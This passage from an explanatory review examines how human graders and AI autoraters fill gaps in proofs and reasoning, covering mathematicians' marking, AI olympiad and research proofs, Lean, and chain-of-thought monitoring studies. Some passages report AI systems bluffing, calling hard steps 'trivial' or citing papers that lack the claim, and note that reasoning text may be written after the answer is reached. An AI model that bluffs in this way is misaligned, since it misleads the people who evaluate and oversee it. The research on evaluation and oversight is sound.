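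The researchers then tried different ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence worked better and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that they were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made their ratings worse.

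AI help can also make people miss the errors that matter most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, many about unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. In one condition, an AI offered up to three possible answers with short reasons. In the other, it split the question into parts and answered the ones it was confident about.

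| Majority answer of three raters | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers: correct where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split into parts: correct where the AI alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the AI was right, the first method of help raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 points and the second by 11.5. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with the two methods, which hid the loss of useful corrections. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference. Neither method was a critique, so a critic that only pointed out faults might do better.

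One proposal is to have people judge critiques of answers instead of the answers, and then critiques of those critiques. In one mathematics test in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), 46.1% of the AI's first answers were correct. People were right 53.1% of the time when judging those answers and 56.3% when judging critiques. Only two more correct judgments out of 64 would produce that increase. Critiques are written in ordinary language, so raters can repair them too. For example, "The second step doesn't follow" could persuade a rater who imagines a reason the critic never gave.

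The experiments with AI help didn't separate false content from missing content, and the two probably need different help. Quoted evidence lets a rater check a stated arrival time, but it is less useful when the answer gives no time. It might even make repair worse, because a rater who sees in a timetable that the 7:15 arrives at 8:40 could credit the answer with saying so. For missing content, the AI could copy out the words in the answer that respond to each part of the question and leave a blank where there are none. Software could check that the copied words appear in the answer. The AI might still copy out "a popular choice" in response to a question about arrival times, but the rater would see that phrase next to the question and be more likely to notice that it doesn't give a time.

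## How mathematicians mark proofs with missing steps

Each statement in a mathematical proof should follow from earlier statements or known results, so a reader can point to the place where a step is missing. Raters of everyday answers can seldom be so precise. They may disagree, for example, about whether "The 7:15 is a popular choice" conveys an early arrival. But mathematicians also leave out steps on purpose and expect readers to fill them in, so anyone who marks a proof has to decide which missing steps the writer should have included.

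### The same gap from a colleague and a student

*How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018) draws on interviews with nine research mathematicians at one American university, and *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reanalyses the same interviews. The mathematicians read proofs of three theorems that might appear in an introductory course on proof. One theorem states that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. The proof begins with the fact that n² + 1 is odd, so n is even, and then checks each even final digit. If n ends in 2 or 8, n² + 1 ends in 5 and isn't prime, which leaves 0, 4 and 6.

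Each theorem came with a complete proof and a shortened one, which left out pieces such as the definition of a new variable. The gaps were small, and all nine mathematicians could follow the shortened proofs. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the shortened proof in a lecture, and asked whether it was correct and suitable for teaching. They then said that a student had written it, and asked for a mark out of ten. The mathematicians also gave the complete proof a mark, again as a student's work.

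Most of the mathematicians accepted the proof from a colleague but became more critical when they thought a student had written it. One said she had assumed that anything from a colleague would be "correct and good". Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in a lecture, and some thought they were useful because students would have to work out the missing step. According to Davies and colleagues, a 2018 analysis found that mathematicians often gave full marks to an instructor's proof and different scores to the same proof from a student.

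Grading also depended on who had written the proof and under what conditions. One mathematician would have accepted the shortened proof about consecutive integers from a student of real analysis, a more advanced course, but not from a beginner. Three would have marked down a gap in homework but forgiven it in a timed exam. Another gave students some leeway because she expected less of them, much as readers in earlier experiments forgave more in non-native writers.

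The interviews can't show how large the effect of authorship is. Everyone first read the shortened proof as a colleague's work, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading it a second time. The questions also changed, and people asked for a mark out of ten will probably look harder for faults than people asked only whether a proof is correct.

### Credit for understanding that isn't on the page

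The shortened proof about n² + 1 goes from "n² is even" to "n is even" without giving a reason. One mathematician said this didn't bother her at all, because a student "wouldn't say it without understanding it". Another gave the proof full marks and said that taking points off in an exam would be too harsh if the student had clearly thought about the problem. A third said that "sometimes we assume people mean what we think they mean", and that students sometimes get away with gaps this way. She thought teachers of an introductory course should hold them more accountable.

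Unlike most readers who repair a text, these mathematicians had noticed the gap and could say what they were adding. They concluded that the missing step (if n were odd, n² would be odd too) was true and easy to supply, and that the student could have supplied it. The first conclusion is enough in a lecture, where the audience wants to know whether the theorem holds, but an exam grader also needs the second, because the mark is supposed to measure what the student knows.

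Raters of AI proofs face the same choice. Someone who needs the theorem can fill a small gap and use the proof, but a rater assessing the model needs evidence that it could have filled the gap itself. The mathematician's reason for trusting the student is weaker for a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of proofs containing a familiar line and could reproduce it without being able to justify it. Any current model could justify this step, but it may be much less able to justify one that took a specialist years to learn.

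Physics graders sometimes assume that students understand steps they left out. *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016) compared marks for two solutions that reached the same correct answer. One student explained the reasoning in detail, revealing two physics mistakes that cancelled out, while the other gave a very brief solution with no explanation. Most of the teaching assistants preferred the brief solution, although its writer might have made the same mistakes. In *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students* (2016), one assistant wrote that the brief solution contained no words and no error, and gave it 10 out of 10 as a quiz answer and 9 as homework.

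*Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017) describes this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. Some instructors deduct marks only if they can show that the student was wrong, while others expect students to show that they were right. An instructor who takes on the burden can give the student the benefit of the doubt without imagining any missing reasoning. Raters may have done the same when they approved film recommendations without seeing the conversation.

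The practice extends beyond teaching assistants. *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (2011) reports that over 77% of 202 scientists and educators gave full credit to a student who wrote only that 64/16 = 4. A student could get the same answer by wrongly crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 4/1. The graders may have thought the question asked only for a number, in which case full marks are fair. But if the mark is meant to measure understanding, this marking favours students who hide their reasoning over those who show a mistake.

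### How far graders' marks differ

Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four mathematicians to mark seven undergraduate proofs, each out of ten. On five of the seven, the highest and lowest marks were at least three points apart. The four agreed that correct logic, clarity, fluency and a demonstration of understanding matter most in a proof, but they still had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led to it. Two graders who agree about every line of a proof can therefore give it different marks because they infer different things about what the student was thinking.

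Mathematicians may agree more about whether a proof is valid than about how good it is. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found that they disagreed widely about its qualities, including its precision. Davies and colleagues cite a study by Weber and Czocher in which mathematicians largely agreed about validity, except for unusual cases such as proofs that rely on a computer or a diagram. Those mathematicians tolerated gaps less if the proof was meant to establish a new result than if it was for recreation. They also considered whether the intended reader could fill the gap.

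### Why a leniency score misses repair

Researchers who study marking often separate a grader's leniency from the quality of the work with the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It uses the formula

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold_k.

P_k is the probability that the grader gives k marks, and P_{k−1} is the probability of one mark fewer. Each writer has an ability, each problem has a difficulty and each grader has a severity, which is low or negative for a lenient grader. The threshold accounts for some marks being harder to earn than others. Researchers can estimate all these numbers together if enough graders mark some of the same work.

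Suppose graders give a proof 0, 1 or 2 marks. The student's ability is 1, the problem's difficulty is 0, and the thresholds are −1 for the first mark and 1 for the second. For a lenient grader with a severity of −1,

log(P₁ / P₀) = 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3

log(P₂ / P₁) = 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1.

One mark is therefore e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as none, and two marks are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as one. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the probabilities of zero, one and two marks are 1%, 27% and 72%, for an average of 1.71 marks. For a strict grader with a severity of 1, the two logarithms are 1 and −1, so the probabilities become 21%, 58% and 21%, and the average falls to 1.00.

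Suppose the student leaves out a step, and the proof as written deserves two points less on the model's scale. Both graders lower their marks. Another grader is as strict as the second but fills the gap while reading and marks the proof as if it were complete.

| Grader | Average mark, complete proof | Average mark, proof with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| Strict | 1.00 | 0.29 |
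| Strict, but fills the gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A grader who repairs proofs looks the same as a lenient one on proofs with gaps. If half the proofs in a batch have gaps and other graders' marks have already determined the quality of each proof, the model will assign the repairing grader a severity of 0 and predict an average of 1.40 for complete proofs and 0.60 for proofs with gaps, although this grader gives both 1.00. No single severity can fit those marks, because severity shifts every mark, while repair raises only the marks for incomplete proofs.

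Researchers can add a term to their statistical model for how each grader treats proofs with gaps, which would identify a grader who fills in missing steps when others don't. But if every grader filled the same gap, their marks would agree, and the extra marks would make the student look more able or the problem look easier in the model's estimates. To detect this, researchers have to compare the marks with a list of the steps that are actually on the page.

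### People and autoraters marking AI proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) published some of the best-known human marks for AI proofs in *Proof or Bluff?*. They gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for school students, within hours of the problems' release, and later added newer models. Each of the 11 models attempted each problem four times. Four judges with a background in olympiad mathematics marked the solutions out of seven, two per problem. The marking scheme gave partial credit for significant progress, and judges could award points for a valid approach that it did not cover.

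The judges were strict. The best model averaged 12.6 out of a possible 42, and most scored 2 or less. Flawed logic, which included unjustified steps, was the most common reason proofs failed. Models also often called a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. The judges didn't supply the missing argument, although a reader might accept that word from a colleague.

Petrov and colleagues then used three of the models as autoraters to mark the same solutions, giving each model the marking scheme and a correct solution.

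| Marked by | Newer version of DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ | Average of all 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 23.8 | 18.7 |

The autoraters were more generous overall, but leniency alone can't explain their marks. A merely lenient grader would still have put DeepSeek-R1 well ahead of QwQ, but o3-mini gave QwQ the highest mark of all. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for autoraters to interpret. They also report that the autoraters gave points for both incorrect and unjustified reasoning.

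These models are now far out of date, but later autoraters were also too generous. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 AI proofs of 272 university-level problems. Two experts marked each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more was a pass. The rubric allowed proofs to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial.

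The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate partly because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, the autoraters DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted implicit steps in standard calculations, while the autoraters required them to be written out. If so, the experts were filling gaps as their rubric allowed. But the study treats expert marks as correct, so if an expert filled a gap too generously, the results would make the autorater look too harsh.

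### Disagreements between expert markers

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 faulty proofs by taking correct solutions to the same USAMO problems and planting errors, such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification. Two people then marked each proof out of seven. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and came within one point on 85%. Their marks for a proof differed by 0.62 points on average, but their average marks for the whole set differed by only 0.08, so hardly any of the disagreement came from one marker being stricter than the other. They disagreed about particular proofs, perhaps because they filled different gaps, or because one of them missed an error or thought it less serious.

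Graders agree more often about whether a proof reaches the right result than about what is wrong with it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the final result was correct. They agreed only 66.7% of the time about whether a solution contained incorrect logic, when deciding by coin toss would have produced 50% agreement.

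*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) looked at 25 proofs that a person had failed but the autoraters had passed. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, marked them without seeing either verdict and also failed 15 of them. But the amount of credit it gave those 15 was different. Its marks were all 0 or 1, and they differed from the person's by an average of 2.9 points.

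### Rules for deciding which gaps count

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports how 30 expert referees judged 39 solutions from four systems, with two or three referees for each solution. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as passes.

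Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the field trying to fix the gap in the proof. If the referee was confident enough in the fix not to need to check it, the revisions were minor. Under this rule, readers can fill gaps, but they have to notice each one and consider whether someone could fill it.

Two solutions from the same system show why that matters. A referee found one step unclear in the system's solution to a problem about Möbius bands. Further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed. In a solution to a probability problem, the system presented a lemma as a consequence of published work, but the referees found a counterexample and the solution failed. Only the first step could be justified, but a reader who trusted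 the writer could have accepted either one without checking.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often gave great detail on the routine parts and little on the hardest steps. Some justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", or by citing papers that did not contain the claim.

Scoring rules can discourage such bluffing. In the third batch of First Proof, released in October 2026, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring takes into account the effort of reading a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. By that standard, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and Siege solved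 three and declined to submit five. If a bluff earns 1 when referees accept it and −1 when they catch it, bluffing has a higher expected score than a blank page only when referees would accept it more than half the time. Ordinary preference ratings have no such penalty, so raters may prefer a hint about the 7:15 to an honest admission of ignorance.

Developers give autoraters similar rules. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs an AI checker to ignore a gap that a competent reader could fill mechanically, and to report one if the proof depends on it and standard methods would not fill it. An autorater that follows this rule has to repair the proof to judge it, and may wrongly conclude that a hard step is mechanical.

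A stricter autorater makes different mistakes. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an AI expand every step of a proof and name the source of each fact used. On 21 proofs linked to First Proof, this AI rejected all 10 invalid ones, while an AI that judged each proof as a whole rejected eight. But the step-by-step AI also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, experts took for granted that a certain group had a technical property, being "linear", because people in that field always assume it. The AI did not add the assumption. Graders can fairly fill this gap because the writer and the intended readers share the convention, but an outsider can't tell from the text that they do.

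Autoraters can also mark proofs wrong for gaps that don't exist. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared proofs with a longer proof by Heath and marked three of them wrong for leaving out the case of a cube. Two experts overturned the verdicts because the problem had not asked for that case.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs for a computer to check. Its core program accepts a theorem only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or theorems that it has already checked, so an author can't skip a step by calling it "trivial". Authors can use a short command that tells Lean to search for missing algebra, but Lean rejects the proof if the search doesn't find steps that the core program can check. An author can also mark a gap with a placeholder, and Lean will warn that the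 proof is incomplete.

Lean also checks every line of a proof equally strictly, however long the proof is. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes 445 machine-generated Lean proofs about semigroups, which are simple algebraic structures. Half of the proofs have 334 lines or fewer, which a person could read. The longest has 333,557 lines, too many for anyone to mark by reading, and took a computer more than a day to process.

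People still have to judge whether a proof's result is interesting, whether its written explanation is good and whether its ideas belong to someone else, because a Lean check doesn't show any of this. First Proof's referees found that several solutions to the Möbius band problem followed a published paper closely, sometimes line by line, without proper credit, and a Lean version of those solutions could still have passed.

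People also have to check that Lean has proved the intended theorem. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the company, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the papers with a model's help, and the model then wrote the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats the connection between the papers and the Lean versions as essential to assessing the work. The proofs that Lean accepted correctly prove the Lean statements, but a reader who relies on the papers also needs those statements to mean the same thing as the papers' theorems.

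One theorem from the interviews, that there is a sequence of 100 consecutive integers none of which is prime, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The complete proof uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 101. The first is divisible by 2, the next by 3, and so on up to 101. But negative numbers are integers too, and under the usual school definition only positive numbers are prime, so the integers from −100 to −1 also satisfy the theorem as written. If the Lean statement allowed negative numbers and used that definition, Lean would accept this answer even though it misses the point of the problem.

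Most readers never notice the loophole because they assume the theorem is about positive integers. Someone who compares a Lean statement with a familiar theorem may repair the statement in the same way, by assuming a condition it doesn't contain. It would be safer to have a second mathematician, who hasn't seen the paper, translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and look for the easiest way to satisfy it.

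## What people read into a model's written reasoning

Developers have many language models write out reasoning before they answer, mainly because this makes the answers more accurate. A mathematician, by contrast, writes a proof for someone else to check. The model's reasoning still reads like an explanation, whether or not it explains how the model reached its answer.

In 2026, overseers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch dangerous behaviour. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed at a hard enough task, so someone who reads the steps may spot a plan to deceive the user. People also read the reasoning to judge whether an answer is right, although Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026)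 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of it.

Both uses are safer if readers can tell which sentences affected what the model wrote next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy and colleagues took a model's reasoning up to a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence. Write M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) for the sentence that model M produces after question q and the first t − 1 sentences of reasoning. The target s_t depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

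M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, the same sentences without s_c),

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its likeliest next word, so random variation could not change the sentence. A second language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases, with scores of 2 or less out of 10 for a change and 8 or more for no change. They checked 200 of these comparisons by hand and found no mistakes.

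In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total, which is 540 metres. Its reasoning began like this:

| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates how many sprints he runs and that each is 60 metres |
| – | Says that it needs to find the weekly total |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
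| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |
| – | Restates that he runs three sprints, three times a week |
| Target | "Each sprint is 60 meters." |

The right answer is C, although B looks right because it gives the length of a sprint. The model still gave the length without B, presumably because the problem states it, but without C it began its next sentence "So first, maybe I should find".

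### What the participants chose

Levy and colleagues used reasoning from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 simple arithmetic problems. They made 50 questions, each with one sentence that changed the target and three that did not. All 80 participants were native English speakers with a university degree, and each answered every question. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without the sentence that changed it. The best scorers earned a bonus.

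On average, participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant got 48%. Participants spent about 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help.

Education and experience with AI made no clear difference. Participants with a master's degree averaged 29%, and those with only a bachelor's degree averaged 28%. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29%, compared with 30% for the 12 who didn't, and frequent users of AI tools did no better than occasional ones. None of the participants had trained in predicting the effects of deletions, so the study can't show whether practice would help.

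The participants often agreed with one another, so they weren't just guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half chose the same sentence. That choice was right on 10 of the 25, or 40%. The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 11 right answers would be 44%. Someone who guessed would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so even the shared answers were not clearly better than chance.

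Participants answered 38% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly but only 21% of those about Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Something about the Qwen-3 questions drew them towards the wrong sentences. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, and the statistical test did not account for some questions being harder than others, so a few unusual questions could explain the gap.

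### Why readers picked the wrong sentence

When people explain something, they usually include a sentence because something later depends on it. Readers who rely on the cooperative principle would expect the same of a model's reasoning, and would repair the text by supplying links between its sentences.

The questions that Levy and colleagues printed in full partly fit this idea. In one, the model calculated that 16 glasses cost $64, with a discount on every second glass, and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought the model's question depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price, but it depended on the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model went straight on to state the total. A reader who takes the model's question as doubt about the discount is supplying a reason for the check, and the deletion test does not support that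 reason.

In another example, the model's reasoning included a question about whether a woman would lose her download progress after her computer restarted. Most participants thought this question depended on the sentence that mentioned the restart, but the correct answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." The same approach sometimes worked, as when participants correctly judged that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" depended on the sentence calculating that 16 students remained.

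In these examples, participants chose sentences that would give a person a reason to write the target sentence. They seem to have added links between sentences with related content and dismissed remarks that sounded like filler. If they had only assumed that every sentence matters, they would have had no reason to prefer a calculation to "Okay, let's see."

The experiment doesn't show that people do this when they read normally. Participants were told that exactly one of the four sentences was crucial, so they had to choose a link even if they would not otherwise have imagined one. People also rarely have to predict how a deletion would change someone's next sentence, so participants may have answered an easier question, such as which sentence best supports the target. In the example about James, B would be a good answer to that question.

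Levy and colleagues did not compare the model's reasoning with reasoning written by people. If a person thinking aloud left out "Okay, let's see," their next sentence might change too, and readers might be just as bad at predicting it. No one rated the quality of the reasoning either, so the experiment can't show whether imagined links raise a score.

### Other ways to define dependence

Deletion can miss a sentence that the model used if the same fact appears elsewhere, because the model can use the other copy. In a problem about sheep, most participants chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model repeated this fact immediately before the target, so deleting that sentence did not remove the fact.

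Deletion can also exaggerate a small effect or miss a large one. Suppose the model gives "Each" a 41% chance of being the next word and "So" a 40% chance. If deleting a filler remark reverses those figures, the whole sentence may change, and the test would then count the remark as crucial. A deletion that cut the chance of "Each" from 95% to 55% would have a far larger effect, but "Each" would still be the most likely word, so the test might show no change.

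Other researchers measure dependence differently. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks how the probability of the final answer changes as the model writes. In one example, the probability jumped from 12% to 67% while the model wrote only that it was substituting x = 3. Hao, Chen and colleagues inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and found that the hints reliably changed the answers (*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, 2026). By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which replacing correct reasoning with irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Readers who do badly by one of these measures might do better by another.

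Emmons and colleagues warn that on easy tasks, a model may work out the answer without the written steps and add them afterwards as a justification. Both models in the deletion experiment solved all the arithmetic problems. Their answers may therefore have depended less on the written calculations than if the problems had been harder, and overseers most need to understand the hard cases.

Even a sentence that passes the deletion test may explain little. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model's reasoning to notes on a whiteboard, left by someone whose memory resets every ten seconds. The notes have to help the writer continue, but they need not make sense to anyone else. As a mathematical example, the researchers use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the results:

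42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

A program needs the first five numbers of a sequence to calculate 42, but the list of those numbers doesn't state the rule. A mathematician who recognises the sequence can supply the rule and may then think the list explains the answer. If the program stored each number with ten added, the list would be just as useful to the program, but it would also mislead the mathematician about the values.

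### Ratings of reasoning with a missing step

To measure inflated ratings, researchers would need two versions of the same reasoning, one complete and one missing a step that the conclusion requires. They would randomly assign each rater a version, collect scores and then ask the raters what the text had stated. They would also need to decide in advance how much the missing step should lower the score, since readers can reasonably fill some gaps themselves.

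*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests two further controls. One is to include solutions with obvious mistakes, to check that raters reject any solutions at all. The other is to tell raters explicitly to look for missing steps. That paper tested autoraters, which passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a calculation deleted. They had to judge only whether the answer followed, so they could defensibly pass a solution if the rest of the text implied the missing calculation. An example in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) looks more like repair. DeepSeek-R1, acting as a grader, excused a missing subtraction because the student had supposedly done it "internally".

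The closest experiment with people is in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), by Park, Deng and colleagues. They showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a situation and an AI's moral judgment with its reasoning, which was either sound or had one planted fault. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

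| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Removing a step lowered trust by 0.37 points, less than half as much as adding a contradiction did, and lowered agreement by only 0.21 points. Park and colleagues found both drops reliable in their statistical model, but their confidence intervals for agreement overlap heavily.

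The missing step may have reduced trust less because fewer people noticed it. Since 15.5% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the other reports must also have been false alarms. Allowing for those, about 28% noticed the missing step, 63% the contradiction and 60% the invented detail. Dividing each loss of trust by the share who noticed gives 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7 points. These figures are close enough to suggest that people who notice a missing step lose nearly as much trust as those who notice the other faults, and that people who miss it trust the reasoning as if it were complete. The calculation is rough because people who already distrusted the system may have been quicker to report errors.

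This is the best evidence here that people don't always penalize a gap in reasoning, but it doesn't show that they filled the gap themselves. Participants who noticed it might not have called it a "factual or logical error". Those who missed it might have supplied the missing step or hardly followed the argument, and nobody asked them what the text had stated. They could also see the picture, so some may have supplied a missing detail correctly. They rated their trust in the system, not the reasoning itself, and that trust depended strongly on whether they agreed with the system's judgment.

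People can be good at finding errors that appear in the text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5. Participants located 95.5% of the errors, apparently 21 out of 22, when the reasoning was presented as plain step-by-step text. They could also report a "missing reasoning step", but the researchers never removed one. Readers notice some gaps without prompting. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people reading long reasoning complained of abrupt jumps and said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions.

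### Credit for having reasoned

Reasoning text might also raise ratings of the answer that follows it. Palod and colleagues gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Each version of the experiment had 25 participants. Those who saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answers. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct, but these figures show an increase only for correct answers.

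When people who saw the full reasoning found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that an explanation made sense was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, though the experiment doesn't show whether readers had filled any gaps in the explanation.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, come closer to testing whether people credit a chatbot with thought that never took place. They asked 234 people to describe personal problems to a chatbot, which replied with a short suggestion. Some participants first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds. The model wrote the panel's text from a separate instruction, and the text described the chatbot's aims but contained no reasoning about the problem. The model's instructions for writing the suggestion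 were the same for all participants.

A panel that promised expert, evidence-based guidance raised scores for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. One participant said the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem". The panel showed no such thinking, so the participant seems to have inferred it from the pause and the promise of expertise. The pause alone probably doesn't explain the higher score, because a panel that promised emotional support lasted just as long and raised the score only to 65.4, an increase that could be due to chance.

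Participants may also have believed the panel's claim to expertise, in which case they missed an error rather than repaired it. The rise in the chatbot's competence ratings, from 5.19 to 5.58 out of 7, could also be due to chance. A follow-up could show every rater the same suggestion, preceded by either a statement of aims or actual reasoning, and ask what work the chatbot had shown. Raters who saw only the aims but described steps of reasoning would have supplied those steps themselves.
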